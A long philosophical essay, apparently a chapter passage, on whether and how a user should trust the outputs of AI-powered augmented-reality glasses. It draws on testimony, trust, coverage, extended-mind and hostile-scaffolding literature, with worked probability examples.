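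Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can testify. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) argues that a system can make assertions only if it is able to be a cooperative speaker, but that a system without this ability can still transmit knowledge in a different way. Ori Freiman has proposed an intermediate category, "quasi-testimony". *How is "AI testimony" possible?* accepts AI testimony outright and therefore rejects this category as unnecessary.

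*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) proposes that language models inherit the products of human testimony without the standing of a testifier, because they learn from what people told each other but take no responsibility for what they produce. The paper adds that this origin in testimony supports a model's output only if the corrections people made to one another survived training. It predicts that general patterns will survive more consistently than information about who made a claim or what counted against it. For instance, a model might state that bakeries in the region open on Sundays but leave out "except in August".

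In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) hold that language models do not form beliefs and only continue text in statistically likely ways. They worry that people accept an answer because it is plausible, and so feel they know something they haven't evaluated. This is a reasonable worry about users, but a model's lack of beliefs doesn't make its answers unreliable. A thermometer has no beliefs either, and its readings can still be reliable. The only way to find out how often a model's answers are true is to check them.

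Much of this dispute is about what to call the outputs. In practice, it matters more to the visitor that someone is accountable for errors. If the passer-by misleads her, she can go back and ask him why he said it, but if the glasses mislead her, she needs a company that will investigate and correct the mistake, whether or not the glasses' output counts as testimony.

### Trust that stops asking

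According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, trust is, to a first approximation, an attitude that leaves a person open to betrayal. This fits trust in friends and doctors better than trust in objects such as ropes. C. Thi Nguyen's account, on which trusting something means taking an unquestioning attitude towards it, fits both. A climber who trusts her rope does not keep asking whether it will hold while she works out her next move. If she has only a frayed rope, she may rely on it all the way down without trusting it, because she worries about it at every step.

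Nguyen thinks people need this attitude because they have too little time and attention to re-examine everything they depend on. They can also withdraw their trust, and a climber who hears a strand of her rope snap will start to question it. Until then, her trust makes her vulnerable because she has stopped looking for problems that would make her reconsider.

This explains why glasses can become more dangerous as they improve. On her first day, the visitor compares every mark with the shop window. After two weeks, she reads "open" and walks in. She has more time to look at the buildings, but she no longer makes the checks that would reveal a change in the software. Nguyen's account describes what trusting the marks involves, but doesn't settle whether she should trust them.

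*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) proposes conditions for when a person should believe what generative AI tells her. It starts from two things that philosophers expect of a trustworthy speaker: competence and responsiveness to the audience's needs. From these, it derives three requirements for generative AI. All three are necessary, so doing very well on one cannot make up for failing another.

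The first requirement is called epistemic humility. The system must show the limits of its competence when the user is deciding whether to rely on it, and suggest what to do about them. A warning such as "Hours last confirmed in March, ring before you walk there" would meet this requirement, but a standard disclaimer that AI can make mistakes does not. The system must also keep its warnings in place when the user pushes back or asks for confirmation. Humility is different from accuracy, because a system can be right and still overstate its certainty, or be wrong and still give a proper warning.

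Epistemic access means that users can inspect and contest an output. They must be able to see whether a cited source supports the particular claim and why the system chose that source, so a citation alone is not enough. The third requirement, resistance to epistemic injustice, is that the system treats users and affected communities as people who know things and does not marginalise their knowledge or experience.

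Karnatak and her colleagues designed the framework for settings such as medicine and law, and say that it applies less well to low-stakes data points. It probably doesn't cover a mark over a bakery, but it fits the translated leaflet in a box of tablets much better. If the glasses translate "not with alcohol" as "with a little alcohol", the visitor needs to know that the small print was blurred and have a way to see the original line or show it to the pharmacist.

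The first requirement, access, gives hearers the positive reasons that reductionists in the testimony debate ask for, and the second, humility, supplies the defeaters that non-reductionists want hearers to look out for. The third is harder to justify as a condition on every belief. A system might dismiss what local people know about their own neighbourhood and still translate a dosage correctly, and the visitor would seem justified in believing that translation. Ignoring what people know will often make a system less accurate, but then it matters because of the errors it causes. The framework is also a set of principles with no way to measure whether a system meets them, so two evaluators could disagree about whether a given warning was adequate.

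### What silence is worth

People also form beliefs because nobody has told them otherwise. If a colleague tells a New Yorker that Canada has declared war on the United States, the New Yorker can dismiss the claim because she would have heard about it by now. Goldberg calls such beliefs coverage-supported, where coverage is how reliably a source would have reported something if it were true.

People often go wrong when they reason that a claim must be false because they would have heard if it were true. In *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, Goldberg recalls telling a friend that extreme global poverty had fallen greatly over two decades. The friend confidently denied it, saying he would have heard. But news outlets had given the fall little coverage, so his not having heard of it was weak evidence that it hadn't happened.

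In *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, Bayruns García sets out Goldberg's five conditions for knowing, from the absence of a report, that something did not happen. Some source must be disposed to report on the matter, and it must reliably uncover and publish such things. Enough time must have passed for a report to appear. The person must not have come across a report, and would have come across one if it existed. In Bayruns García's example of how this can fail, a white factory worker in 1980s Detroit rejects a co-worker's account of police mistreating Black drivers because he has seen nothing about it in the paper, when in fact injustice has kept the story from reaching him.

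The same conditions apply when the visitor sees no hazard sign by a path and infers that the path is safe. The town's workers put up signs promptly, so the first three conditions hold, and she has seen no sign, so the fourth does too. But if her glasses sometimes mistake hazard signs for advertisements and hide them, the last condition fails, because the town could mark a hazard properly and she would still not see the sign.

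A calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 10% of paths have a hazard sign and that the visitor, without glasses, notices 95% of the signs and never imagines one that isn't there. Out of 10,000 paths, 1,000 have a sign, and she misses the sign on 50 of these. She therefore sees no sign on those 50 paths and on the 9,000 that have none, or 9,050 in total. When she sees no sign, the chance that the path has one is 50 out of 9,050, or about 0.55%.

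Now suppose her glasses silently remove 30% of the signs. They hide 300 of the 1,000, and she notices 95% of the remaining 700, which is 665. She misses 335 signs and sees no sign on 9,335 paths. The chance that a path has a sign when she sees none is now 335 out of 9,335, or 3.6%, about six and a half times as high as before. In general, if *p* is the share of paths with a sign and *c* is the coverage, this chance is *p*(1 − *c*) divided by *p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*). The glasses have reduced *c* from 95% to 66.5%.

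In both cases the path looks clear to the visitor. If she doesn't know about the removals, she will go on acting as if the chance were 0.55%. If the glasses hid every hazard sign, she would learn nothing by looking, and the chance would stay at the original 10%.

The damage is greatest where signs are common. Beside building works, perhaps half the paths have a sign. Someone who sees none there would normally face a 4.8% chance that one is present, but with the glasses the chance is 25%. The calculation also assumes that the glasses remove signs at random. If they mostly hide bright printed placards, because those look most like advertisements, an average figure for all signs will understate the danger wherever workers use placards.

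Levy's *Social Epistemic Warrant?* (2026) applies the idea of coverage to expert opinion. He argues that ordinary people can dismiss a bad objection to climate science without seeing anyone answer it, because a good objection would have changed experts' minds and the news would have spread. He limits this argument to broad questions of public importance. The public might not hear, for example, that specialists had revised the date of a Bronze Age eruption.

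Levy also concedes that relying on good coverage to dismiss a bad objection may seem no different, to the person doing it, from relying on bad coverage to dismiss a good one. He thinks people have to live with this because they cannot avoid relying on experts. This argument is less persuasive for the glasses, since the visitor can take them off.

### Two reports from one model

The visitor could check a second source. Suppose she thinks a museum is equally likely to be open or closed, and two sources each give the right answer 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 81 cases out of 100 and both are wrong in one. When they agree, they therefore have an 81 in 82 chance of being right, or 98.8%.

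But the mark in her glasses and the answer in her earbuds may come from the same model. If the two always make the same errors, they are both right in 90 cases out of 100 and both wrong in ten. She may well feel more confident when they agree, but the chance that they are right is still 90%, as it was after the first report.

Most real cases fall between these. Suppose that half the time the second source copies the first, and otherwise it answers independently. If the two agree, the probability that their answer is correct is then about 94%. Two apps from different companies could easily be in this position if they use the same directory of opening hours.

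When two outputs come from a shared model and have identical errors, they never contradict each other, so she also loses the disagreements that would prompt her to look more closely. Two independent sources, each 90% accurate, would contradict each other 18 times in 100.

A check on a device's report is independent if it would not share the errors of the system that made the report. The check can be useful without being very accurate. If a passer-by is right only 70% of the time but gets his information from walking past the museum, his agreement with the glasses raises the chance that they are right from 90% to about 95%. Asking the model again would help the visitor less, even though the model is more accurate than the passer-by.

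### When ordinary sights need testing

So far the visitor has been able to trust her eyes about things the glasses do not alter. Palermos (2016), in *Augmented Skepticism*, considers what would happen if she could no longer tell what the glasses had altered. Turner (2022), in *Augmented Reality, Augmented Epistemology, and the Real-World Web*, develops this idea by considering a future device that would replace the smartphone and add photorealistic objects to the user's surroundings.

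Traditional skepticism holds that nobody can know anything about the physical world. Augmented skepticism is the more modest claim that such knowledge becomes much harder to get. Someone without a device who sees a chair in normal light can reasonably believe that it is there, but someone used to lifelike virtual chairs first needs to check, for example by touching the chair or walking round it. Turner points out that people could injure themselves by trying to sit on a virtual couch or by walking into a real wall they took for a virtual one.

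Most overlays would not cause this problem, because nobody mistakes a floating arrow or a line of text for a physical object. Turner still expects lifelike overlays, because shoppers will want virtual clothes to look real and some people will wear virtual jewellery or tattoos. Others will have a motive to deceive. He borrows an example from the philosopher Erica Neely, in which an estate agent uses AR to make a house look in better condition than it is and then overprices it.

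How often users would need to check whether an object is real depends on how common virtual objects are. If one chair in 10,000 were virtual, a person who saw a chair could reasonably believe it was real without touching it, just as people now assume shop windows are real although a few are painted. In a showroom where half the furniture was virtual, she would need to check nearly every time. Turner and Palermos show that in places like the showroom, seeing an object could stop being enough reason to believe it is real, but they don't show that this would happen everywhere.

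The checks also have limits. Turner mentions research on devices that simulate touch, which would make a virtual cup feel solid. Touch doesn't help when the device hides a real object, because the visitor doesn't know where to reach. Taking off the glasses exposes both kinds of edit, but smart contact lenses, which Turner also discusses, would be harder to take off.

### Companions who see something else

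People often settle doubts about what they see by asking whoever is with them. Turner argues that AR would make this harder. He describes two kinds of "real-world filter bubble". In one, people use different platforms, so one company's users see a virtual piano in a square where another company's users see a virtual sign. In the other, people share a platform that personalises what each of them sees. He imagines a person who already thinks a city is dirty and dangerous. Their device brings litter into sharp focus and reports recent crimes on every street. A second person thinks well of the city and their device hides the litter, so both can say they have seen for themselves what the city is like.

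Turner compares this with the traditional problem of other minds, which includes the question of how we can know that other people experience the world as we do. Philosophers usually illustrate it with far-fetched cases, such as someone who sees blue where everyone else sees red. In what Turner calls the problem of other augmented minds, the differences are real and people have to cope with them in daily life.

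The hazard-sign example shows how this affects a companion's value as a check. Suppose the visitor's glasses hide 30% of signs, and she and her companion both look for signs by the path and see none. Suppose also that the companion notices 95% of the signs visible to him, and that his lapses of attention are independent of hers.

| Who else looks and sees no sign | Chance that a sign is there |
|---|---|
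| Nobody | 3.6% |
| A companion whose glasses hide the same signs | 3.2% |
| A companion whose glasses hide 30% of signs, independently of hers | 1.2% |
| A companion without glasses | 0.19% |

In this case, a companion is least useful as a check when his view matches the visitor's, although Turner emphasises the harm of people seeing different things. He can catch only what she misses through inattention, and the glasses cause most of her misses. A companion with a different filter is a better check, though still much weaker than one with no filter.

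Turner's worry is more convincing when companions disagree. If neither wore a device and her companion said "There's a sign by the gate", the visitor would look again and probably find it. If both wear glasses, hers might be hiding a real sign, or his might be showing him a virtual one. His report then tells her less about the path, and pointing at the spot won't settle which explanation is right.

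Turner also fears that people who cannot afford AR, or choose not to use it, will lose standing in a society that no longer shares their experience. If that happened, AR users would be discounting the people best able to tell them what is there without AR.

### Restoring default trust

One could reply that people already trust many things without testing them, and could trust well-designed glasses in the same way. Palermos proposes that the law require virtual objects to have visible borders or a see-through effect, so that users wouldn't have to keep checking what is real. This would largely answer augmented skepticism about added objects. But the visitor already knew that the word "open" was virtual, and a border wouldn't help her find out whether it was true. Borders around added objects also can't show her what the device has removed.

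The other way to restore trust is a good track record, which would also satisfy local reductionists. This works for marks that the visitor routinely tests. But she tries the doors of shops marked "open" and walks past those marked "closed", so two weeks of accurate "open" marks give her little evidence about the "closed" ones. A software update can also change the device overnight, and the track record is then evidence about the old version, not the new one.

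When a device removes things from view, its record can look perfect because the user doesn't see what it wrongly removed. Suppose she walks 200 paths, 20 of which have hazard signs. The glasses hide six of the signs, and she notices about 13 of the other 14. Every sign she sees is genuine, so if she comes to no harm on the other paths, she has no experience of the glasses making a mistake and would count them as right on all 200.

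She can get better evidence by looking for signs with the glasses off and then putting them on to see whether any disappear. If the glasses hide 30% of signs at random, the chance that the first ten all stay visible is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%, so she would almost certainly discover the problem. But she would have to check about 100 paths to find ten signs. Glasses that hid only 1% of signs would pass the same test about 90% of the time.

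## Whether a perceptual device can be part of the user's mind

Testing the glasses on a hundred paths is a lot of work, and people don't test their own memories this way. Someone who remembers where she parked her car just walks to it. The extended mind thesis holds that tools outside the body can be parts of a person's mind. If the glasses could become part of the visitor's mind, perhaps she could rely on them as she relies on her memory, without such testing.

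### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed the extended mind thesis in 1998. In their main example, two people want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto has mild Alzheimer's disease, so he writes useful information in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address in it and sets off too.

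Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, just as people believe thousands of things they aren't thinking about. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the entry guides his behaviour the way Inga's memory guides hers.

In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark answers the objection that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook, and formed a belief about the street when he read it. Clark says that one could also describe Inga as believing only that her memory held the address. That would be a strange description, because she uses her memory without thinking about it. Otto is so used to his notebook that he uses it without thinking about it too.

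The example relies on the parity principle, according to which something outside the head is part of a person's thinking while it does a job that we would readily call thinking if it happened inside the head. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that notebooks and brains work too differently to be classed together. For example, people tend to remember the first and last items on a list best, and a notebook has no such pattern. Clark replies that he and Chalmers never claimed that the two work alike, only that information stored in either one guides reasoning and behaviour in the same way.

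Another of Clark and Chalmers's cases is closer to a pair of glasses. Someone playing the video game Tetris can rotate a falling shape in her imagination or press a button that rotates it on the screen. A future player might have a display in her eye that rotates the shape when she thinks a command. The display does the same computation as the button, but it is much less obvious that the rotation happens outside her mind. If a Martian were born with this machinery, Clark and Chalmers think we would call the rotation mental without hesitation.

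They don't count every useful object as part of the mind. Clark lists three rough conditions:

1. The resource is reliably available, and the person typically uses it.
2. The person endorses its information more or less automatically, trusting it about as much as a clear memory.
3. The information is easy to get when the person needs it.

Otto's notebook meets all three conditions, but a book on a shelf at home does not. Clark also excludes searching Google on a phone, because he thinks people examine the results too critically for it to meet the second.

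### From web pages to glasses

Paul Smart, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, has spent more than a decade applying these conditions to the internet. He argued in *The Web-Extended Mind* (2012) that the web at the time was not particularly suited to extending minds, but that new ways of interacting with it might be.

Smart (2017), in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, argues that ordinary web pages do badly on access because the fact a person wants usually sits among a lot of other material. The philosopher David Ludwig had replied that anyone can find Charles Darwin's date of birth at the top of Darwin's Wikipedia article. Smart points out that the date might move after the next edit or appear somewhere else on a different screen.

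The trust condition is harder to assess. People have little control over what others put online, so they have reason to be more careful with online information than with their own memories. But Smart warns against assuming, without evidence, that they are. If, as Lack and colleagues reported, fewer than 1% of people click a link to verify Google's AI summaries, Clark's reason for excluding Google may be weaker than it was.

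Smart's alternative to web pages is the Real-World Web, in which online information becomes part of how people ordinarily see and move through their surroundings, without having to turn away to a screen. As Turner explains, Smart thinks that AR could meet the conditions that today's web fails, partly because the software would anticipate what users need to know. In one of Smart's examples, a friend walking with you in a forest asks whether you know what kind of tree that is. You say "Sure" and hold a leaf in front of your headset. Software identifies the leaf, and the headset displays the species name. Smart asks whether you knew the species all along.

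Smart (2021), in *Shedding Light on the Extended Mind*, examines a working app for Microsoft's HoloLens headset. An imaginary gallery visitor called Gustav looks at a painting and makes a hand gesture. The headset photographs the painting, sends the image to an online recognition service, and looks up the result in a database drawn from Wikipedia. After about six seconds, the title and artist appear beside the painting. In a small test, the app misidentified two paintings. It attributed Klimt's *The Kiss*, for example, to Francesco Hayez, who painted a different picture with the same title.

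To help Gustav catch such mistakes, the app also displays a picture of the painting it has found. He can compare the picture with the painting on the wall and ignore the answer if they differ. But if he checks every answer, he doesn't seem to endorse the information automatically.

Smart thinks Gustav can still meet the condition, which is meant to ensure that the stored information predicts what the person will do. If Otto often doubted his notebook, he might read "53rd Street" and go to 52nd, so we couldn't say he believed the entry. But if he crosses out old entries and always skips them, he still believes the others. In the same way, Gustav reliably accepts answers when the pictures match and rejects them when they don't. This is a good reply, and it means a device could include a quick check and still be a candidate for part of the mind.

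Availability is a bigger problem. Gustav takes off the headset when he leaves the gallery, and the next day he may be unable to name a painting he "knew" the day before. Smart replies that only the information has to be available, so a phone app could provide it when Gustav isn't wearing the headset. Smart also raises an awkward comparison with someone who reads the printed labels under the paintings. She can answer every question while she is in the gallery, but few people would say she knew the titles before she read them.

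The visitor with the AI glasses is more like the label reader than like Otto. Otto wrote down things he had learned, but the visitor has never learned when the bakery opens. If quick access to an answer were enough for belief, she would already have beliefs about the opening hours of every shop in every town her glasses cover. Philosophers call this unwelcome growth of the mind cognitive bloat. Smart proposes excluding slow sources, since we might credit someone with knowing an answer that takes her a few seconds to get but not one that takes minutes. That rules out a trip to the library, but it won't rule out AI glasses, which are getting faster.

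The thesis applies better to how the visitor forms beliefs than to the beliefs themselves. The philosopher Brie Gertler divides Clark and Chalmers's argument into two parts. The first concerns processes, such as working out a sum with a calculator that someone always keeps clipped to them. The second, more contentious part concerns particular beliefs, such as Otto's about the museum. The visitor's glasses could be part of the process by which she forms beliefs about shops, as the Tetris player's display is part of the process of rotating shapes, without storing any of her beliefs beforehand. Even then, her experience of seeing the word "open" could be entirely in her head, because Clark and Chalmers allow that conscious experience may depend only on the brain.

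### AI as part of the self

Clark applies the idea to AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), where he argues that it is human nature to build "hybrid thinking systems" that include non-biological resources. He thinks recognising this should change how people see AI's threats and promises. In an interview that Stephen Downes quotes on his website, Clark says he expects people to extend their minds routinely with more personalised AI, but he adds that the outside information must be properly integrated with what the brain knows.

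Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, want researchers to model AI as a working component of each user's cognition, mainly because AI affects what people attend to and how they see their options before they start to deliberate. Someone who reads a summary of her messages, for instance, begins with the software's selection of what matters. They conclude that controlling AI from outside is not enough to make it safe, and that designers should instead aim for "co-regulation", in which people keep responsibility for goals and value judgements, AI handles large-scale pattern recognition, and each constrains the other.

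This is a position paper, and its main reason doesn't establish that AI is part of anyone's self, because a billboard also catches people's attention before they deliberate, and nobody counts it as part of a passer-by's mind. The paper suggests measuring how closely a person and an AI are coupled by how much the decisions of one reveal about the decisions of the other. But a person who copied every suggestion would score very highly, and such copying is close to what Gutoreva and her colleagues call cognitive surrender, handing over one's judgement without reflection. To prevent it, they want AI systems to justify their claims, signal uncertainty and draw on diverse sources. These demands are sensible, but they invite people to scrutinise AI as they would an adviser rather than a memory.

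### What would follow for the visitor

If the glasses are part of the visitor's mind, relying on them is like relying on her eyes. Unless something gives her a reason for doubt, she may believe the mark over the bakery without first collecting evidence that the glasses are accurate, just as she may believe that the bakery's door is green. Anyone who secretly changes the marks is then interfering with her mind as well as misinforming her. Carter and Palermos even argue that deliberately damaging a device that is properly integrated into someone's thinking is a form of personal assault.

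If the glasses are not part of her mind, she should scrutinize their output as she should that of any other outside source. Secretly changing the marks would still wrong her, but in the way that selling her a doctored map would.

The glasses could be part of the visitor's mind and still be inaccurate. People judge colours badly under yellow street lamps, and those who know this don't trust their eyes to match socks there. If Otto had copied the address wrongly, he would walk to the wrong street whether or not the notebook was part of his mind. TrueTemp's device is inside his head and very accurate, yet most philosophers deny that he knows the temperature. The thesis could at most entitle the visitor to trust the glasses initially, and she would have to stop trusting them when she saw the chairs stacked on the bakery's tables.

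### Resources that other people can manipulate

Kim Sterelny, a philosopher of biology, doubts that she should have even that permission. He argues that tools such as notebooks and compasses operate in a "common and often contested" space, where other people can sabotage them or use them to deceive. The parts of a body have evolved to work together, so the signals between them tend to become more reliable and need less checking. But signals from outside the body may come from an enemy, as when female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the mating signals of other species and eat the males that respond.

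Animals and people therefore guard against deception when they perceive things. A cat crossing a lawn may stop and look hard even when the way seems clear. Sterelny thinks a notebook isn't part of its user's mind because using it requires this kind of vigilance. If he is right, the visitor must accept her glasses' output automatically for them to meet the trust condition, but a sensible person wouldn't do that with something others can manipulate.

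Clark replies that people often perceive things without being on their guard. In experiments on change blindness, viewers of a short film miss large changes to a scene while attending to something else. Clark's explanation is that the brain treats the scene as a stable store of information it can consult when needed, because in everyday life nobody is secretly changing the scene. He concludes that what matters is how much people guard against a source in practice: "The lower the defenses, the closer we approximate to an internal flow." If Otto noticed that someone was altering his notebook and became cautious, the notebook would stop being part of his mind.

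Sterelny could answer that people's actual vulnerability matters more than their checking habits. Clark points out that the brain is vulnerable too, since psychologists can induce false memories. He thinks the relevant standard is the normal level of vulnerability, and that people's checking habits are a good guide to it. If Otto doesn't worry about forged entries, his notebook is probably secure enough.

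This may be a reasonable way to draw the boundary of the mind, but it oddly lets the glasses' status depend on whether their maker deceives the visitor. Suppose the maker starts leaving out shops that pay it no commission. If it keeps the policy secret, she goes on trusting the glasses, so by Clark's test they remain part of her mind, but if it announces the policy and she becomes cautious, they no longer are. People's checking habits are also a good guide to danger only when they have had a chance to discover it. Otto might recognise a forged entry by the handwriting, but the visitor sees no trace of a shop that her glasses left out.

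Defenders can add that automatic trust doesn't have to be blind. Michaelian has argued that people don't accept everything their memories produce, because the brain evaluates a memory as it retrieves it. According to Smart, Clark has since said that the information in Otto's notebook goes through the same automatic, unconscious checks. An entry placing the museum in Paris would presumably strike Otto as wrong immediately. The same checks would protect the visitor if her glasses marked the bakery as a fire station, but they wouldn't catch a plausible error, such as the wrong closing time.

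### Tools that work against the user

Sterelny's objection concerns tools that other people might turn against their users. In *Hostile Scaffolding*, Ryan Timms and David Spurrett discuss tools that work against their users from the start. They define cognitive scaffolding as anything external that changes the mental demands of a task, such as a jacket hung on the bathroom door so that you remember to wear it. Scaffolding is benign if the changes serve the interests of the person doing the task, and hostile if they undermine those interests and serve someone else's.

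The definition requires a beneficiary as well as a victim. A badly designed calendar that makes people miss appointments isn't hostile, because nobody gains. Timms and Spurrett's main real-world example is the electronic gambling machine, along with the systems casinos use to manage it, which make money for the casino at the player's expense.

They also distinguish shallow from deep scaffolding, though the difference is one of degree. A jacket on a door is shallow because it is only a cue, while a slide rule is deep because it does much of the calculation. Most of the marks in the visitor's glasses are shallow. A feature that compares every pharmacy in town and displays a single route would be deep, and she would find it harder to notice a bias in it because she would see only the result.

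It isn't always clear whether scaffolding is hostile. When the commission-driven glasses send the visitor to the pharmacy on the square, they serve her interest in finding a pharmacy but undermine her interest in finding the nearest one. For hard cases, Timms and Spurrett suggest either working out the person's overall interests or judging the scaffolding by whether the person succeeds at the task. The second is simpler, but the answer depends on how one describes the task, and a maker could always choose a description that favors the device.

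Sterelny himself suggested in 2010 that such exploitation was unlikely to be a serious problem. He thought sharing a resource keeps it reliable, and that exploiting people through it would probably not be worth it. These reasons apply to a street sign, which the whole town uses and anyone can correct. They are weaker for AI glasses, which can show each wearer something different, so nobody else sees the error. Once the software exists, changing one more label also takes almost no effort.

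Hostile scaffolding doesn't refute the extended mind thesis. Timms and Spurrett say that their argument is not about the boundaries of minds, and a defender can point out that ordinary minds also contain things that harm their owners, such as compulsions. But hostile scaffolding shows that a device can be closely integrated with its user's thinking and still work against the user's interests. People readily let objects do some of their thinking, which enables them to use a slide rule but also makes them vulnerable to gambling machines. Spurrett, Colombetti and Sutton (2025), in *Scaffolding Bad*, introduce a collection of papers on the harms of scaffolding, while agreeing that external tools contribute a great deal to people's mental lives. Sahebi and Parvizi-Wayne, in *LLM-"friends" are hostile scaffolds in the age of loneliness*, argue that AI companions damage their users' overall interests.

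### A device that its maker can change

Otto decides what goes into his notebook, but the maker of AI glasses can change how they work overnight. In 1998 the philosopher Keith Butler raised a related worry about control, arguing that external objects cannot belong to the mind because the brain always makes the final decision about what a person does. Clark answers that this argument would exclude most of the brain from the mind as well. Long-term memory doesn't make final decisions either, and a mind without it would hardly be recognisable.

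That answer works against Butler, but the maker of the glasses raises a different problem, because it has its own aims and can alter what the visitor sees whenever it likes. Nobody has such routine access to Inga's memory of the museum's address.

Smart argues that engineers could replace the online services behind a device without affecting its status, as long as it still guided the user in the same way. This covers an update that makes translation faster, but not one that changes which shops the glasses mark. Clark's appeal to normal vulnerability doesn't help the defender here either, because remote changes are normal for a connected device. By that standard, the glasses are much more vulnerable than the notebook.

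Ardoline and Lenzo (2025), in *The cognitive and moral harms of platform decay*, describe how makers can come to misuse this power. A company first attracts many users with a useful, convenient and usually free service, then sells business customers access to those users. Ardoline and Lenzo argue that the resulting decline in the service does cognitive as well as moral harm. Glasses that first marked every shop and later dropped those that paid no commission would follow the same pattern.

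A defender of the thesis could accept all this and conclude that the devices' makers need stricter limits. If an update changes part of someone's mind, she should at least be able to refuse it and keep the old version. Without that right, it is hard to see how the glasses could be hers in the way her memory is.

The maker could also switch the service off. Clark told New Scientist that people who extend their minds with generative AI and other online services become vulnerable if those services become unavailable, for example in a power cut. This vulnerability doesn't show that the glasses were never part of the visitor's mind, since people can also lose a biological memory in an accident. But she would notice immediately if her glasses went dark, while a change in the marks could go unnoticed for months.

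### Smoothness and checking

The smoother a device is to use, the stronger the case for counting it as part of the user's mind, but the fewer chances she has to catch its errors. If the marks appear instantly, without the visitor having to ask for them, she can get them more easily and is more likely to accept them without thinking. A delay or an extra step is annoying, but it gives her a moment to look at the bakery's windows.

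We can use a simple model to estimate how many false marks she might believe this way. Suppose the glasses make errors at random, she checks a share *k* of the marks, also at random, and a check always reveals an error. On average, she will believe (1 − *k*)/*k* false marks before she catches the first one: none if she checks every mark, one if she checks half, and 19 if she checks one in 20. If she checks one in 20 and 5% of the marks are wrong, it would take her about 400 marks on average to catch an error, or nearly two weeks at 30 marks a day.

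The glasses' error rate doesn't appear in the formula. Making them more accurate spreads the 19 mistakes over a longer period, which is a benefit, but it doesn't help her find out sooner that something is wrong. And if she responds to the greater accuracy by checking only one mark in 100, she will believe 99 false marks before she catches the first.

Smart suggests that checking could be an early stage of using a device. Gustav compares the pictures carefully at first and learns how far to stand from a painting. After a long run of correct answers, he stops checking and turns off the display panel. Like the visitor after two weeks of accurate marks, he would then miss a change in the software. His habit of not checking is harmless only as long as he and the device's maker want the same things. *Do No Harm* argues, following Sterelny, that describing such tools as smooth and transparent hides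 the underlying conflicts and so leads to harm.

Gustav would do better to leave the panel on. Comparing two pictures takes only a glance, so checking does not always make a device much less smooth to use. But his check shows only whether the app has recognised the right painting. Smart concedes in a footnote that a designer could make the app display the right picture with the wrong artist, and Gustav would accept it.

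It is difficult for the visitor to compare the edited street with the real one when the glasses remove something. They would have to show her that they had hidden it, perhaps by leaving a faint outline on the bakery's door. The removal would then be less smooth, but she could lift the glasses and read the notice about the funeral.

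## Experiments that alter what people see and hear

A faint outline on the bakery's door would help the visitor only if she recognised that her glasses had drawn it. If she took it for a crack in the paint, she would have no reason to lift the glasses. Whether she recognises it depends on what psychologists call distal attribution, in which the brain assigns a sensation to an object in the world instead of to the body part or device that delivered it.

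### How a sensation becomes an object

Rosenberg (2025) explains in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* that people experience a model of their surroundings, which the brain infers from sensations and constantly updates. Rosenberg's example is a hiker who puts her walking stick down on soft mud one step ahead. She feels soft ground in front of her rather than a soft stick, even though only the stick touches her hand, and she adjusts her stride.

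This can take a lot of practice when the sensation is unfamiliar. *The Unfolding Space Glove* describes a device that helps blind people sense the space around them through vibrations on the hand. After two hours of use, the wearers' comments gave no clear sign that they felt objects in space rather than vibrations on their skin. In Paul Bach-y-Rita's early experiments with another device of this kind, participants trained for 20 to 40 hours, and one for 150. Learning is easier with AR because it mostly delivers images to the eyes, which people already use to locate things.

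A virtual object can be convincing without being an accurate copy of a real one. In *Perceptual Design of a Virtual Rigid Surface Contact*, Rosenberg (1993) asked seven people to push a motorised joystick against a series of virtual walls and rate qualities such as how hard each wall felt and how crisp the first contact was. Some walls felt convincingly rigid even though the joystick couldn't come close to the stiffness of a real wall. He compared this to a sketch of a cube, which people recognise as easily as a photograph of one because it includes the features that matter.

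Seven people's ratings of a joystick are weak evidence about sight, but Rosenberg makes the same point about AR in his 2025 chapter. He argues that the brain needs sensations that are consistent with one another more than it needs detailed ones. The furniture in a dark room seems just as real as it does in bright light, even though people can barely see it. But if someone bumped into a table there and their leg passed through it, the table would immediately stop seeming real.

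### Annotating a view and changing the model

Rosenberg uses distal attribution to separate two kinds of technology that people often call AR. Some devices only annotate a person's view, as when a pair of glasses displays a line of text. Others change the viewer's model of reality, because the brain accepts the virtual object as part of the surroundings. He reserves the term "true augmented reality" for the second kind and gives four conditions for it:

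1. Virtual objects keep their place in the real scene in three dimensions, as precisely as people can perceive.
2. The user can interact naturally with both real and virtual objects.
3. Real and virtual objects affect each other believably, so a virtual book doesn't sink into a real desk.
4. Sight, sound, touch and the sense of where one's limbs are match in time.

What people sense also has to change predictably when they move. If the software stops the book at the desk's surface but the user's hand keeps moving down, the book looks right but the hand is in the wrong place, and the illusion may fail.

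These conditions come from a system Rosenberg built for the US Air Force in the early 1990s. It combined cameras, sound and a motorised frame worn on the upper body. According to the project's website, *virtual fixtures 1991 1994*, one aim was for operators to accept overlays as "real and tangible aspects of the ambient reality".

Rosenberg would call the word "open" over the bakery an annotation, while a virtual chair in a passthrough headset could be true AR. He thinks Apple's Vision Pro and Meta's Quest 3 are the first consumer devices to achieve true AR, and that their users could easily confuse real and virtual things. He worries most about advertising, since a company could pay to place products, or even people, in someone's surroundings without marking them as virtual.

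More evidence is needed that people who perceive an object as part of the world also believe that it is real. *Presence and distal attribution* (Loomis, 1992) describes distal attribution in users of virtual displays as feeling in touch with a simulated environment "while fully cognizant of being in the real environment". Rosenberg's own car wash example supports this, since he feels his car moving although he knows that it is parked and the rollers are moving. So the visitor could see a virtual chair as solid and still know that it isn't there. Whether she would be deceived depends on whether she had reason to suspect the chair, and a lifelike, unmarked advertisement might give her none.

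The distinction also says little about which device is more likely to mislead her, since an obvious label can still be wrong.

### Where the 70-millisecond figure comes from

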